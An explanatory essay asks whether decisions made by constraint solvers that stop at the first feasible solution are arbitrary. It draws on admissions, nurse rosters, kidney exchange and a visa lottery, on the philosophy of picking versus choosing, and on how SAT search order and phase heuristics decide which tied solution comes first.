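# Are First-Feasible Solver Decisions Arbitrary When Many Outcomes Satisfy the Constraints?

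## Decision procedures that return the first solution found

A constraint solver is a program that searches for an outcome that meets a list of conditions. Employers use solvers to draw up rosters, universities to timetable exams, and transplant organizations to match kidney patients with donors. An analyst specifies the conditions, the solver returns one outcome, and the organization acts on it. Usually many other outcomes would also have been acceptable. When the solver stops at the first acceptable outcome it finds, the details of its search determine who works on Sunday or who receives a kidney, and perhaps nobody thought of those details as a choice between people.

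### Constraints, solvers and feasible sets

Rossi, van Beek and Walsh (2007), in *Constraint Programming*, define a constraint satisfaction problem as a set of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and a set of relations that must hold among the variables. In their example of a university's exam timetable, the variables are the times and places of the exams. One constraint limits the number of students in each room to its capacity, and another forbids two exams at the same time if any student takes both. A solver searches for a feasible assignment, which gives every variable a value and satisfies every constraint. The feasible set contains all such assignments.

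Feasible sets can be enormous even when the problem looks small. Google's *Constraint Optimization*, part of the documentation for its free solvers, describes a company with four employees and three shifts a day, so one employee is off each day. There are 24 ways to fill a day and therefore 24^7, or more than 4.5 billion, ways to fill a week. Further constraints, such as a minimum number of working days for each person, reduce that number, but rarely to one.

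A much smaller case is easier to follow. A course has two free places and four applicants, A, B, C and D. The admissions office must fill both places, and it must admit at least one of A and B. Write *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for four variables that equal 1 if the office admits the applicant and 0 if it does not. The constraints are then

*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 2 and *a* + *b* ≥ 1.

Four applicants make six possible pairs. The second constraint rules out CD, which leaves a feasible set of five: AB, AC, AD, BC and BD. The constraints do not determine which of these a solver returns. That depends on how the program searches, for instance on which variable it fixes first and which value it tries first.

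The same thing happens in the introductory exercise for CP-SAT, Google's main constraint solver. Three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the only constraint is that *x* and *y* differ. Eighteen of the 27 possible assignments satisfy it. Google's published program returns the first solution the solver finds, which is *x* = 1, *y* = 0, *z* = 0. The constraint gives no reason to prefer that assignment to the other 17.

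A solver can return the same solution every time even when infinitely many satisfy the constraints. In the forum thread *Solution uniqueness of feasibility problem*, a user of CVX, a package for modelling optimization problems, described a problem with two continuous variables, three simple inequalities and no objective. The user expected the solver to pick at random and return a different point on each run, but every run gave *x* = 2.5831 and *y* = 3.4889. The reply was that CVX and its solvers are deterministic, and that anyone who wants different solutions should consider adding an objective.

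### Three stopping rules

An objective is a function that gives each outcome a number to minimize or maximize, such as cost or the number of transplants. A feasible outcome is optimal if no other feasible outcome has a better value. *Objectives*, from the manual for Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, states that most optimization problems have multiple optimal solutions, and many more whose objective values are close to the best.

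While it searches, a solver for problems with yes-or-no or whole-number variables keeps track of two figures. One is the objective value of the best solution so far. The other is a bound, a value that the solver has proved no solution can beat. The distance between them is the optimality gap. Gurobi's *MIPGap* defines it as

gap = |*z*<sub>P</sub> − *z*<sub>D</sub>| / |*z*<sub>P</sub>|,

where *z*<sub>P</sub> is the value of the best solution so far and *z*<sub>D</sub> is the bound. A gap of 5% means that the solution in hand might already be optimal and is at worst 5% away, measured against its own value. The gap measures what the solver has proved, so it can be wide even when the solution is in fact the best one.

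These definitions distinguish three stopping rules. The first-feasible rule stops the solver at the first solution that satisfies the constraints, whatever its objective value. A gap rule stops it once the optimality gap falls below a tolerance set by the user. The first-best rule stops it once it has proved a solution optimal, and the solver returns that solution even if others tie with it.

Suppose the admissions office scores applicant A at 90, B and C at 80 each, and D at 70, and asks for the pair with the highest total. Suppose also that the solver has proved that no feasible pair can exceed 170. Each rule then permits a different range of outcomes.

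| Pair | Total | Gap | First feasible | First within 10% | First optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 170 | 0% | possible | possible | possible |
| AC | 170 | 0% | possible | possible | possible |
| AD | 160 | 6.25% | possible | possible | excluded |
| BC | 160 | 6.25% | possible | possible | excluded |
| BD | 150 | 13.3% | possible | excluded | excluded |

A stricter rule leaves less to the search, but even the strictest of the three leaves it the choice between B and C.

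All three rules are in ordinary use. The scheduling library PyJobShop offers a one-line switch for the first-feasible rule, which its *Solver tips* recommends when any feasible schedule will do. AIMMS's *First Feasible Heuristic Continue* describes a search mode that stops at a feasible solution by default. Octeract's equivalent option is off by default, and *FIRST_FEASIBLE_SOLUTION* warns that the engine will exit at the first feasible solution "even if it’s a very bad one". Gurobi uses a gap rule by default and reports any solution within a tolerance of 0.01% as optimal. On a plan costing 10 million dollars, that tolerance is 1,000 dollars. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* notes that the final solution can be much closer to the best than the tolerance requires, because the gap tends to close in jumps. Programmers can also set a time limit, after which the solver returns the best solution it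 has found.

A small tolerance in the objective can allow a large difference in a quantity the objective leaves out. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that maximizes one of two quantities. When the first quantity is at its maximum of 100, the second can take any value from 1 to 100, so a planner who also cares about the second might get its best value or its worst. The paper then shifts one corner of the feasible region very slightly, as a revised cost estimate might. Now the only optimal point has the second quantity at 1, but giving up one unit of the first raises the second to 100. A tolerance just over 1% permits either point, and the user may never learn that the other existed.

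A solver that stops at its first solution can still return a good one. PyJobShop's demonstration has six identical tasks and two machines, a fast one that takes one unit of time per task and a slow one that takes three. When set to stop at its first solution, the solver returned a schedule that finished in five units, which is the proven minimum. Every schedule that finishes in five units puts exactly one task on the slow machine, but it can be any of the six. If each task were a different customer's order, nothing in the model would explain why that customer's order was put on the slow machine instead of another's.

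### Feasibility as optimization with a constant objective

When there is no objective, the first-feasible rule, which ignores quality, coincides with the first-best rule, which requires it. Boyd and Vandenberghe's chapter *Convex optimization problems* treats a search for any feasible point as an optimization problem whose objective is zero everywhere. Let *f*(*x*) be the objective and *p*\* its best achievable value. The optimal set contains the feasible points where *f*(*x*) = *p*\*. If *f*(*x*) = 0 for every *x* and at least one feasible point exists, then *p*\* = 0 and the optimal set is the entire feasible set. Any other constant would work as well as zero. Without scores, all five pairs of applicants therefore tie for best.

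Gurobi, a commercial solver, works this way. According to the support thread *How Gurobi solves a optimisation problem that doesn't have an objective?*, it uses zero as the objective if the user supplies none. A member of Gurobi's staff explains in another thread, *solving ILP models without an objective function*, that the solver therefore stops with the status "optimal" as soon as it has a feasible solution. CP-SAT behaves the same way. Google's guide to CP-SAT distinguishes "optimal" from "feasible", which means that the solver has found a solution but has not established whether it is the best, and the exercise with *x*, *y* and *z* ends with "optimal". If a roster was built without an objective, a manager can conclude from the status "optimal" only that the roster breaks no rule.

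The equivalence is useful because much of the research on how solvers choose between tied solutions concerns problems with objectives. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A school has three places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. The school wants to fill as many places as it can. Four outcomes fill all three: the twins with any one of the other three applicants, or those three without the twins. In the paper's tests, two commercial solvers, Gurobi 9.1.1 and CPLEX 12.9, run with default settings, always returned the outcome without the twins, whatever the order of the variables. If a constraint that the school must fill all three places replaces the objective, the same four outcomes become the feasible set of a problem with no objective, and any argument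 about the unfairness of the tie applies equally to that problem.

The equivalence does not predict which solution the solver will return. The rewritten problem has the same four outcomes, but an objective can steer a solver's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide its search, so removing it may change the result. The equivalence also fails if a designer states an objective but stops the solver at the first feasible solution. In the admissions example, BD scores 150 and AB scores 170, so they are not tied by the office's own measure. The Gurobi staff member warns that a solution obtained this way is very likely to be poor.

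A tie also means something different when there is no objective, though the mathematics doesn't show it. Demeulemeester and colleagues assume that the decision-maker finds all the tied solutions equally desirable, which is reasonable when someone has chosen an objective with care. When nobody has written an objective, the outcomes tie because nobody ranked them, and the people responsible might have strong views about the five pairs if they saw the list.

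### Where such procedures occur, and why designers stop early

Staff rosters, exam timetables and factory schedules are the standard applications of these procedures. The user who asked the question in Gurobi's support thread had a scheduling problem and wanted to know only whether a workable schedule existed. Stopping at the first feasible schedule is harmless in that case, because any workable schedule gives the same yes-or-no answer. Which schedule the solver returns starts to matter when somebody puts it into effect.

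Kidney exchange is a case with higher stakes. Patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with one another, and exchange programs look for a good set of swaps using integer programs, which are optimization problems with whole-number variables. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) write in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* that, because an integer program yields one solution, the choice of included patient-donor pairs is "left up to the whims of solvers". This is an example of the first-best rule, in which the search determines the choice among solutions that are tied on the program's objective.

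In two-sided matching, theory can identify which side the procedure favours. A matching of men and women is stable if no man and woman would both rather have each other than the partners they received. Several stable matchings can exist for the same preferences. When the men propose, the Gale–Shapley algorithm returns the one that gives every man the best partner he could have in any stable matching. *Fair Stable Matching* (2026) recounts that this matching also gives every woman the worst partner she could have in any stable matching. Another stable matching does the reverse, so stability alone does not favour the men.

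Planning systems built around AI models can have the same structure. A language model proposes plans one at a time, a checker tests each against fixed constraints, and the system carries out the first plan that passes. The choice then depends on which plans the model tends to propose first, just as a solver's result depends on its search order. Some systems use a conventional solver for the search instead. For example, IBM's *CHUK MCP Solver* gives AI agents access to CP-SAT for scheduling and resource allocation.

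Speed is the most common reason to stop early. Constraint problems are in general NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly, and finding even one solution can take a long time. Finding the best solution and proving that it is the best can take far longer. A solver that stops at the first feasible solution avoids this extra work. Sometimes its heuristics find a feasible solution right away, and it never has to search systematically.

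Other designers stop early because they have no objective to optimize. People who agree that nobody should work two shifts in a row may disagree about whether seniority or family duties should count for more. Viens and colleagues add that some concerns, such as how a public utility commission would rank the options, are unknown when the analyst builds the model or do not fit into it. Designers may also stop early out of caution, because a system that searches hard for the highest score may reach it in an extreme way that they never wanted.

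### What the constraints settle and what the search settles

For any of these procedures, one can ask which features of the outcome come from the constraints and any objective, and which come from the search. Demeulemeester and colleagues provide a way to answer this for each person affected. They divide people into those selected in every optimal solution, those selected in none, and those selected in only some. The search can't change the result for anyone in the first two groups, but it determines who is selected from the third. Unless one solution can include everyone in the third group, returning a single solution leaves out somebody who could have been selected.

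In the admissions example without scores, the outcome for all four applicants depends on the search. With the scores and the first-best rule, only AB and AC remain, so A is always admitted, D is always rejected, and the search determines whether B or C gets the other place. With a 10% tolerance, all four outcomes depend on the search again.

If the office uses no scores and the solver returns AC, an official can tell D why C and D could not both get in, but no constraint explains why A and C got in instead of B and D.

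## What it means to call a decision arbitrary

Suppose the solver returns AC, the office turns D down, and D complains that the decision was arbitrary. D might mean several things, and answering one complaint may not answer the others.

The decision might be *unreasoned*, if nobody has stated a reason for favouring AC over BD. It might be *unstable*, if the result would have changed had the office typed the four names in another order or altered some other feature that shouldn't matter. It might be *unpredictable*, if an applicant who knew the procedure and all the facts still could not have worked out the result beforehand. It might be *unaccountable*, if the official, the analyst who wrote the constraints and the company that sells the solver can each say that somebody else made the choice. Or it might be *unlawful*, if it fails a legal standard. The best-known such standard is American.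 Federal courts set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the agency ignored something relevant or cannot give a reasoned explanation for what it did. That test applies to government agencies, so a shop's staff roster can be unreasoned without failing it.

### Cases in which the senses come apart

Two children want the last seat at a football match, and their father tosses a fair coin to decide who gets it. Nobody could have predicted the result, and no reason favours the child who won over the child who lost. But the father can justify tossing the coin, because the children had equal claims, they could not share the seat, and the coin gave neither an advantage. The result is justified by the procedure that produced it.

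A fixed solver default can make a decision predictable without giving a reason for it. Suppose the admissions office's solver works down the file from the top and admits each applicant if the constraints allow. It admits A, then B, and both places are full. Anyone who has seen the file and knows the default can predict AB. But nobody has given a reason for AB, or for working from the top. If the office had listed the applicants in reverse, the same default would have produced BD.

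In one real lottery, the legal sense of "arbitrary" differed from the others. The United States awards 50,000 "diversity" visas a year in an order that must by law be random. For 2012, the State Department received almost 15 million petitions. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the Department's new program did not randomize the petitions but took them in the order they were stored on the hard drives, so 98% of the winning petitions had arrived on the first two days of a thirty-day window. The other 2% won because the database had left gaps on the drives when petitions came in very fast, and had later filled those gaps with newer petitions. About 22,000 winners had seen their results by the time the Department took them down. The Department cancelled the draw and held another, in which most of the winners who had sued were not selected.

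An engineer who knew about the fault could have predicted the first draw fairly well. That draw was also unstable, since a petition's place on a disk determined whether it won, and it was unlawful because it was too orderly. Nobody could have predicted the winners of the second draw or explained why one petitioner won and another lost, and the court let that draw stand. The words "arbitrary and capricious" came up only over the decision to cancel, which passed that test because the Department had a good reason for it. The first draw was also accountable, at least in the sense that somebody had to answer for it. A former official explained the fault in sworn declarations, and the Department's inspector general reported on how it came about, but the first winners got no remedy.

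### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish *choosing*, where differences in people's preferences determine what they take, from *picking*, where their preferences are symmetrical and they take an option without a reason to prefer it. In *Changing one's mind*, Ben-Menahem (2020) separates three situations in which the 1977 paper defends picking as rational. In the first, a shopper takes one of several identical cans of pickles from a shelf. In the second, someone faces two doors that look the same, one of which hides a treasure, and opens one at random. In the third, a traveller could compare hotels in detail but books one without doing so, to save time and effort.

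A first-feasible solver can be in the same position as any of these people. If it puts one of six identical tasks on the slow machine, the choice is like taking a can of pickles and needs no justification. If the admissions office has no scores, the applicants may be more like the doors, because they look alike on the form even though one would flourish on the course and another would drop out. Guessing is then justified only while the office can't get better information. An office that has scores and still stops at the first feasible pair resembles the traveller, whose choice is justified only if the time saved was worth the worse hotel.

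All three of these people live with the result themselves, so they are an imperfect comparison for someone allocating places or shifts to others. Symmetry of preference concerns only the picker, and an admissions officer can be perfectly indifferent between AC and BD while none of the four applicants is. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, points out that picking need not be trivial, because it is defined by the balance of reasons, not the size of the stakes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, thinks that picking sometimes makes sense in government. But the officer's indifference can't fully justify the decision when the consequences fall on somebody else.

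It is also easy to mistake a hard comparison for a tie. Suppose B has better marks and C has had fewer chances to study. The office may be unable to say which of them has the better claim. If their claims were exactly equal, one extra mark for B would settle the matter, but here it would not. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) says that it seems wrong for a person to pick arbitrarily in hard cases like this. *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* accepts picking as a legitimate way to make a hard choice, but rules out another kind of arbitrary selection, which it calls plumping. A model that leaves out both marks and background will show B and C as tied whether their claims are equal or just hard to compare.

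The solver's behaviour looks like picking, but a picker is indifferent, and it is hard to see what indifference would mean for a solver. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, counts taking "the option they see first" among the ways in which people pick, and the first-feasible rule is almost the same. The solver, however, has no preferences between AC and BD, symmetrical or otherwise, and code that somebody wrote causes each step of its search.

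It seems better to say that the office picks, using the solver. Sunstein similarly says that a person who makes a decision by drawing a card has delegated it to the deck, and so turned choosing into picking. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, treats picking, randomizing and deferring as different ways to decide when reasons don't settle the matter. An office that acts on whatever the software returns, without having thought about ties, may be deferring more than picking.

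The decision to use the solver can have reasons even where the outcome has none. Sunstein calls this a second-order decision, a decision about how to decide. He would weigh the burden of deciding against the harm from mistakes, though he warns that no simple scale measures both, and he counts inconsistency, unfairness and shirked responsibility as further dangers. By that standard, a hospital with one evening to publish a roster for 200 nurses has an excellent reason to use a solver. But this is a reason to settle ties quickly, and it does not favour the order of the staff file over a rota or a draw if either would take about as long. In some offices nobody will have decided how to break ties, because the solver was chosen for its speed and came with its own way of breaking them.

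Nobody can demand a reason for every step of a decision. When a father tosses a coin to choose between two children, someone must assign heads to one of them, and there is no reason to prefer either assignment. This does no harm, because the father can't know which child it will help. An analyst who sorts a file by surname may also not know whom the order will help, but the same surnames will come first again next week, so the order may keep helping the same people.

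### The same arbitrary decision, many times over

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, examines whether repetition makes a moral difference to arbitrary decisions. They write mainly about employers and lenders. In one example, a hiring manager interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces. They think a rejected candidate's most plausible complaint is that the rule serves the manager's own aims badly, since she will miss good workers. But people have no general duty to strangers to pursue their own aims efficiently, so the arbitrariness by itself wrongs no one. The manager may still do wrong if she announced other criteria and candidates relied on them, or if she uses the rule to exclude people by race or sex.

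Now suppose every employer in the sector buys the same screening software, including its shoelace rule. If ten employers each reject half of all candidates and their quirks are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. If they share one tool, the chance is one in two. Creel and Hellman call such a system an algorithmic leviathan. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) quotes their definition, which refers to "uniform judgments across broad swathes of a sector". Exclusion on that scale does serious harm, so it needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and even a rule that serves the employers' aims may not have a good enough one. Creel and Hellman therefore try to reduce the uniformity. Where several models perform about equally well, they propose that employers pick one at random for each decision, so that candidates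 don't face the same rejection everywhere.

The first half of this argument fits tied solutions badly. There, "arbitrary" means "bad at serving the decision-maker's own aims", and a solver that returns AC when AB ties with it serves the office's aims perfectly. Its choice is therefore not arbitrary by that definition, even though B and C had the same score and only C got in. Creel and Hellman consider the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, but reply that a breach of it is just inefficiency again, because a better tool would have selected both people. Here no tool could select both B and C, because there are only two places and A is sure of one. Their reply therefore doesn't answer B's complaint, although B may not have been wronged unless the office owed B an equal chance.

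The argument also depends on rejected candidates being able to apply elsewhere. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* notes that some decisions, such as those about immigration into a country, deliberately have only one decision-maker. A single arbitrary refusal there excludes a person as completely as a leviathan would. A patient with access to only one kidney exchange is in much the same position. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* adds that separate models can be arbitrary in the same way if their developers use the same dataset. These cases weaken the claim that isolated decisions are harmless more than they weaken the case for randomizing, which a single authority can still do.

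*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that repeated rejection is as bad as it sounds. It questions whether being screened in by employers should carry any weight beyond whether the person ends up with a job. If 100 people want 50 jobs and employers fill them all, 50 people go without, whether or not the employers use the same screening tool. In later work, which the same paper reports, Creel argues that people shut out by a uniform system could reasonably reject it if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of moving it to others. That condition is hard to meet when the number of jobs is fixed, unless getting through the screening is worth something in itself. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) argues that deliberate variety among models is desirable in settings where uniformity is a greater worry than arbitrariness in individual decisions.

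Solver decisions repeat more obviously over time than across organizations. Two hospitals with the same solver have different staff and constraints, so a nurse who does badly at one has no special reason to expect the same at the other. But a single hospital may solve almost the same problem every week. Suppose that any of five nurses could take the Sunday shift, that the model contains no record of earlier weeks, and that a deterministic solver reads the same staff file each time. One nurse then works all 52 Sundays in a year, although a rota would give each of the five about ten, and every weekly roster still satisfies every constraint. Creel and Hellman's reasoning seems to carry over from many decision-makers to one that decides many times. One Sunday shift is a minor burden, but giving the same nurse every Sunday for a year needs a justification, and the order of the staff file isn't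 one. The condition that defeats the argument about jobs is easy to meet here, because the nurses can take turns.

### Three tests

An organization can check its own procedure for some of these faults without much expense.

One check is to relabel the people and rerun the solver. Let B and C exchange rows in the file, each taking their own scores and requirements along. If the office first admitted A and C and now admits A and B, the place went to a row and not to a person. In symbols, let *P* be the problem, *S*(*P*) the outcome that the solver returns, and π a reshuffling of the people among the rows. The procedure passes if

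*S*(π(*P*)) = π(*S*(*P*))

for every π, so that reshuffling the rows changes where people appear in the answer but not who they are.

No deterministic solver can pass the test when two people are exact duplicates in the model and there is room for only one of them. Swapping them leaves the problem unchanged, so the solver selects the same row, which now belongs to the other person. The organization can either add something that distinguishes the two and stays with each person when they are swapped, such as an application number, or draw lots. If it draws lots, the selection probabilities pass the test, even though a single draw may not.

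A decision can stay the same when the variables are reordered and still be arbitrary. In Demeulemeester and colleagues' school example, the solvers that left out the twins did so whatever the order of the variables, though nobody had a reason to leave them out.

Another check is to run the solver again with a different random seed, the number that fixes its pseudorandom choices, such as how it breaks ties, while keeping everything else the same. If someone's result changes, the seed helped determine it, and few officials would defend a seed as a reason for refusing someone a place. A fair lottery run on a computer also fails this check, but by design. If twenty different seeds all give the same outcome, either the constraints and objective permit only that outcome, or the solver reaches the same one out of many every time, as it did for the CVX user. These cases can be told apart by adding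 a constraint that forbids the outcome just found and running the solver once more. If it returns a different outcome that is just as good by the stated objective, the original was one of several.

The last check is to ask whoever is responsible for a reason for the outcome that doesn't mention the solver, its settings or the layout of the file. "The solver returned it" doesn't qualify, but "AB has a higher total than BD" does. So does "C won the draw that we announced in March", which justifies the result by the procedure.

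An official who looks for long enough after the decision will find something that C has and B lacks. If that quality is a genuine reason for choosing C, then B should get the place instead when B has the quality and C lacks it. The office can test this by swapping the two facts in the model and rerunning it. If the quality does not appear in the model, it played no part in the solver's result.

Rerunning a solver with different labels or a different random seed can reveal that its decision is unstable, and asking for the reason behind an outcome can reveal that there was none. Reruns cannot settle whether anyone is accountable for the decision or whether it is lawful, because that depends on who had authority over it and which law applies.

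### "Any feasible outcome will do"

An organization that fails all three tests might not be troubled. It might reason that it has nothing more to want, because it stated its requirements and the outcome meets them. The full argument is as follows.

1. Every outcome in the feasible set satisfies all the stated constraints.
2. The stated constraints express everything that matters to the decision.
3. So no feasible outcome is better than another in any way that matters.
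4. If no available outcome is better than another, the decision-maker may return any of them.
5. So the decision-maker may return any feasible outcome, including the first one the solver finds.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and line 3 follows from the two premises above it. The weak premise is 2.

The everyday version of the argument is that all feasible outcomes are acceptable, so any of them will do. The word "acceptable" hides the weak premise, because it can mean either that nobody has ruled an outcome out or that the outcome is as good as any other. People who write constraints usually have the first, weaker meaning in mind, as when they require that rooms not overflow or that nurses not work two shifts in a row. AB and BD are both acceptable in that sense, although the office's own scores for them differ by twenty points.

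Leaving out the scores does not make premise 2 more plausible. If the designers wrote no objective because people could not agree on one, that disagreement is evidence that the constraints omit something that matters.

The premise is sometimes true. When six identical tasks run on two machines, nothing need matter except when the last one finishes. A defender of the argument can also say that the premise is easy to repair, because the analyst can add a constraint whenever somebody objects to an outcome. That is a fair reply, and many good models were probably built this way. But it relies on the objection reaching the analyst. The nurse who works every Sunday sees a series of rosters, each unobjectionable on its own, and may never learn that the other four nurses could have taken the shift just as well.

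Premise 4 also has a gap, because "better" there means better for the decision-maker's purposes. AC and BD might serve the college equally well even though the choice between them matters a great deal to C and D. If equal claims call for equal chances, the college is not free to choose whichever pair it likes.

An organization can test premise 2 before anyone is harmed by having the solver produce a dozen feasible outcomes and showing them to the people who will have to defend them and to some of the people they will affect. The premise is probably safe if nobody minds which outcome the organization adopts, but if people argue about which is best, the constraints have left something out.

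## How search order determines which solution comes first

When a solver stops at the first solution it finds, its search method determines which solution that is. Some solvers fix one variable after another, some start from a random guess and repair it, and some move between the corners of a continuous region. Many commercial products combine several of these methods. The example of four applicants for two places can show how most of them work.

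### Backtracking search

A backtracking search assigns values to variables one at a time. The variable order determines which variable it assigns next, and the value order determines which value it tries first. If no solution is compatible with the values chosen so far, the search returns to the latest decision it can still change and tries the other value.

Suppose the search takes the applicants in the order A, B, C, D and tries "admit" first. It admits A and then B. Both places are now full, so it refuses C and D and returns AB. If the search keeps the same order but tries "refuse" first, it refuses A. The office must admit at least one of A and B, so the search admits B. It then refuses C, admits D because no one else is left for the second place, and returns BD.

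If we reverse the order and try "admit" first again, the search admits D and then tries to admit C. That would fill both places without A or B, so it goes back and refuses C. It then admits B, refuses A and returns BD.

| Variable order | Tried first | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | admit | A in, B in, C out, D out | AB |
| A, B, C, D | refuse | A out, B in, C out, D in | BD |
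| D, C, B, A | admit | D in, C out, B in, A out | BD |
| D, C, B, A | refuse | D out, C out, B in, A in | AB |

If the search tries "admit" first, it always admits the first applicant in the file, because each of the four applicants belongs to at least one feasible pair. If it tries "refuse" first, it always refuses that applicant, because each of the four is also missing from at least one feasible pair.

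Good solvers detect dead ends early. After admitting D, for example, a solver might deduce that C can't also get in and never try it. This makes the search faster, but it doesn't change which solution comes first as long as both orders stay fixed, because either way the search abandons only branches that contain no solution.

### A search order as a serial dictatorship

Economists would call the "admit first" search a serial dictatorship, a procedure in which people take turns in a fixed order and each person keeps only the outcomes she likes best among those that earlier people have left. Demeulemeester and colleagues apply it to integer programs with tied solutions. Their algorithm goes down a list of people and, for each one, adds a constraint that the solution must include her. If an equally good solution still exists, the algorithm keeps the constraint. Otherwise, it removes it. A backtracking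 search with one variable per person does the same thing if it tries "admit" first, although nobody has announced a priority order.

The same paper shows that an objective can produce this result too. The first person on the list adds a bonus of 1/2 to any solution that includes her, the second adds 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. For the order A, B, C, D, the solver would maximize

½*a* + ¼*b* + ⅛*c* + 1⁄16 *d*.

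AB then scores 3/4 and BD only 5/16. Each bonus is larger than all the later ones combined, so on a list of 200 nurses, the first would count for more than the other 199 together. If an office states no objective and its solver uses a fixed order and tries "admit" first, the office gets the same results as if it had adopted this lopsided objective.

The comparison with a serial dictatorship depends on having one variable for each person. Suppose instead that a roster has one variable for each day of the week, whose value is the nurse who works that day, and that nobody may work more than two days. The search goes from Monday to Sunday and tries five nurses in alphabetical order. The first nurse gets Monday and Tuesday, the second Wednesday and Thursday, the third Friday and Saturday, the fourth Sunday, and the fifth no shifts. An early surname is an advantage if the hospital pays by the shift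 and a burden if the shifts are unpaid on-call duty. An analyst probably chooses between variables for people and variables for days based on speed.

Input order does not fully explain which solutions commercial solvers return. In the example of the school and the twins, an "admit first" search among the four tied outcomes selects the twins in half of the 24 possible orders, those where their variable comes first or second, but Gurobi and CPLEX never selected them.

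### How satisfiability solvers pick variables and values

In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, every variable is either true or false and every constraint is a clause, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. The requirement to admit A or B is the clause "*a* or *b*". The analyst can limit the places to exactly two with eight more clauses, which require that, of any three applicants, at least one gets in and at least one doesn't. Google's CP-SAT has a SAT solver at its core, so the same methods also build rosters and timetables.

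*Designing New Phase Selection Heuristics* (Shaw and Meel, 2020) describes how a modern SAT solver works. The solver chooses a variable and a value for it, then fills in every other value that follows. If this violates a clause, the solver identifies the choices responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination. It then undoes some of its choices, often many at once. Every so often it clears all the values and starts again, keeping some of the statistics it has gathered.

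The simplest way to choose a value is to try the same one first every time, which is called a default polarity. According to *A Dynamic Phase Selection Strategy for Satisfiability Solvers* (2012), the widely used solver MiniSat sets each variable it chooses to false by default. CP-SAT's settings, documented in OR-Tools' *Interface SatParametersOrBuilder*, also start with "false" and take the variables in order. PrecoSAT instead uses the Jeroslow–Wang heuristic, which prefers the value that satisfies more clauses and gives short clauses more weight. A clause with two conditions counts for 1/4 and one with three for 1/8. In the admissions problem, admitting A satisfies "*a* or *b*" and three of the longer clauses, which adds up to 5/8, while refusing A satisfies three of the longer clauses, which adds up to 3/8. The figures for B are the same. A solver that works down the file from the top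 and calculates these weights once at the start returns AB. With MiniSat's default, it would return BD.

The meaning of "false" for an applicant depends on how the analyst defined the variables. If *a* = 1 means that A is admitted, a solver that tries "false" first will try to reject everyone. The analyst could just as well have used 1 to mean rejection. The same solver would then try to admit everyone and return AB instead of BD. Both models permit the same outcomes, and few people checking the constraints would notice the difference.

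Most modern solvers stop using the default for a variable once they have given it a value. When the solver undoes a choice, it stores the value and uses it again the next time it chooses that variable. Shaw and Meel explain that this technique, called phase saving, is meant to keep good solutions to parts of the problem that the solver may otherwise lose when it jumps back a long way. Phase saving also makes the result depend on the earlier search, so a small difference early on can lead to a different solution.

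The variable order also changes during the search. Many solvers keep an activity score for each variable, raise it whenever the variable appears in a newly learned clause, and reduce older scores over time. They choose the variable with the highest score next. If a nurse's leave and qualifications make her hard to schedule, the variables for her shifts will probably appear in many of these clauses, so the solver will tend to decide her shifts early. Whether that helps her depends on which value the solver tries first.

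Researchers usually judge these rules by speed. Shaw and Meel ran the solver that had won a 2019 competition on 400 benchmark problems, varying only how it chose values after going back just one level. It solved 237 problems with saved values, 239 with random values, 237 with "always false", and 235 with the opposite of the saved value. These four rules can lead to different solutions, but the comparison did not cover which solutions they returned. Judging the rules by speed makes sense if the user only wants to know whether a solution exists, but it means that a hospital's solver may try one value before another because doing so solved two more benchmark problems out of 400.

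### Why random choices do not give equal chances

Choosing both the order and the values at random does not make every solution equally likely. *Uniform Solution Sampling Using a Constraint Solver As an Oracle* (Ermon, Gomes and Selman, 2012) shows this with the formula "*x*₁ or *x*₂", which has three solutions: both variables true, only *x*₁ true, and only *x*₂ true. An even draw would return each a third of the time.

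Suppose the search decides *x*₁ first. Half the time it sets *x*₁ to true. It is then free to set *x*₂ either way, so "both true" and "only *x*₁" each come up with probability 1/4. The other half of the time it sets *x*₁ to false, which forces *x*₂ to be true, so "only *x*₂" comes up with probability 1/2. If the search decides *x*₂ first, the same happens with the names exchanged. Each order is equally likely, which gives

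P(both true) = ½ · ¼ + ½ · ¼ = 25%,

P(only *x*₁) = ½ · ¼ + ½ · ½ = 37.5%,

and the same 37.5% for "only *x*₂".

The bias arises because the search chooses each branch with equal probability, even if one contains more solutions than the other. The two solutions with *x*₁ true share a probability of one half, while the only solution with *x*₁ false has a probability of one half by itself.

In the admissions example the effect is small. With random order and random values, the search returns AB one time in six and each of the other four pairs 5 times in 24, while an even draw would return each pair one time in five. The effect can be much larger, as in a pharmacy with one pharmacist and ten assistants, where assistants may work only if the pharmacist is there. If the pharmacist is in, any combination of assistants is allowed, which makes 1,024 solutions. If not, the only solution is an empty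 shop. The empty shop is one of 1,025 solutions, but a search with random order and random values returns it about 9% of the time. If the search always decides the pharmacist's variable first, it returns the empty shop half the time.

A solver could correct this by weighting its random choices. In "*x*₁ or *x*₂", *x*₁ is true in two of the three solutions, so the search should set it to true with probability 2/3. Ermon and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose, because people often sample solutions to estimate such proportions. Calculating them exactly amounts to counting solutions, which is thought to be harder than finding one.

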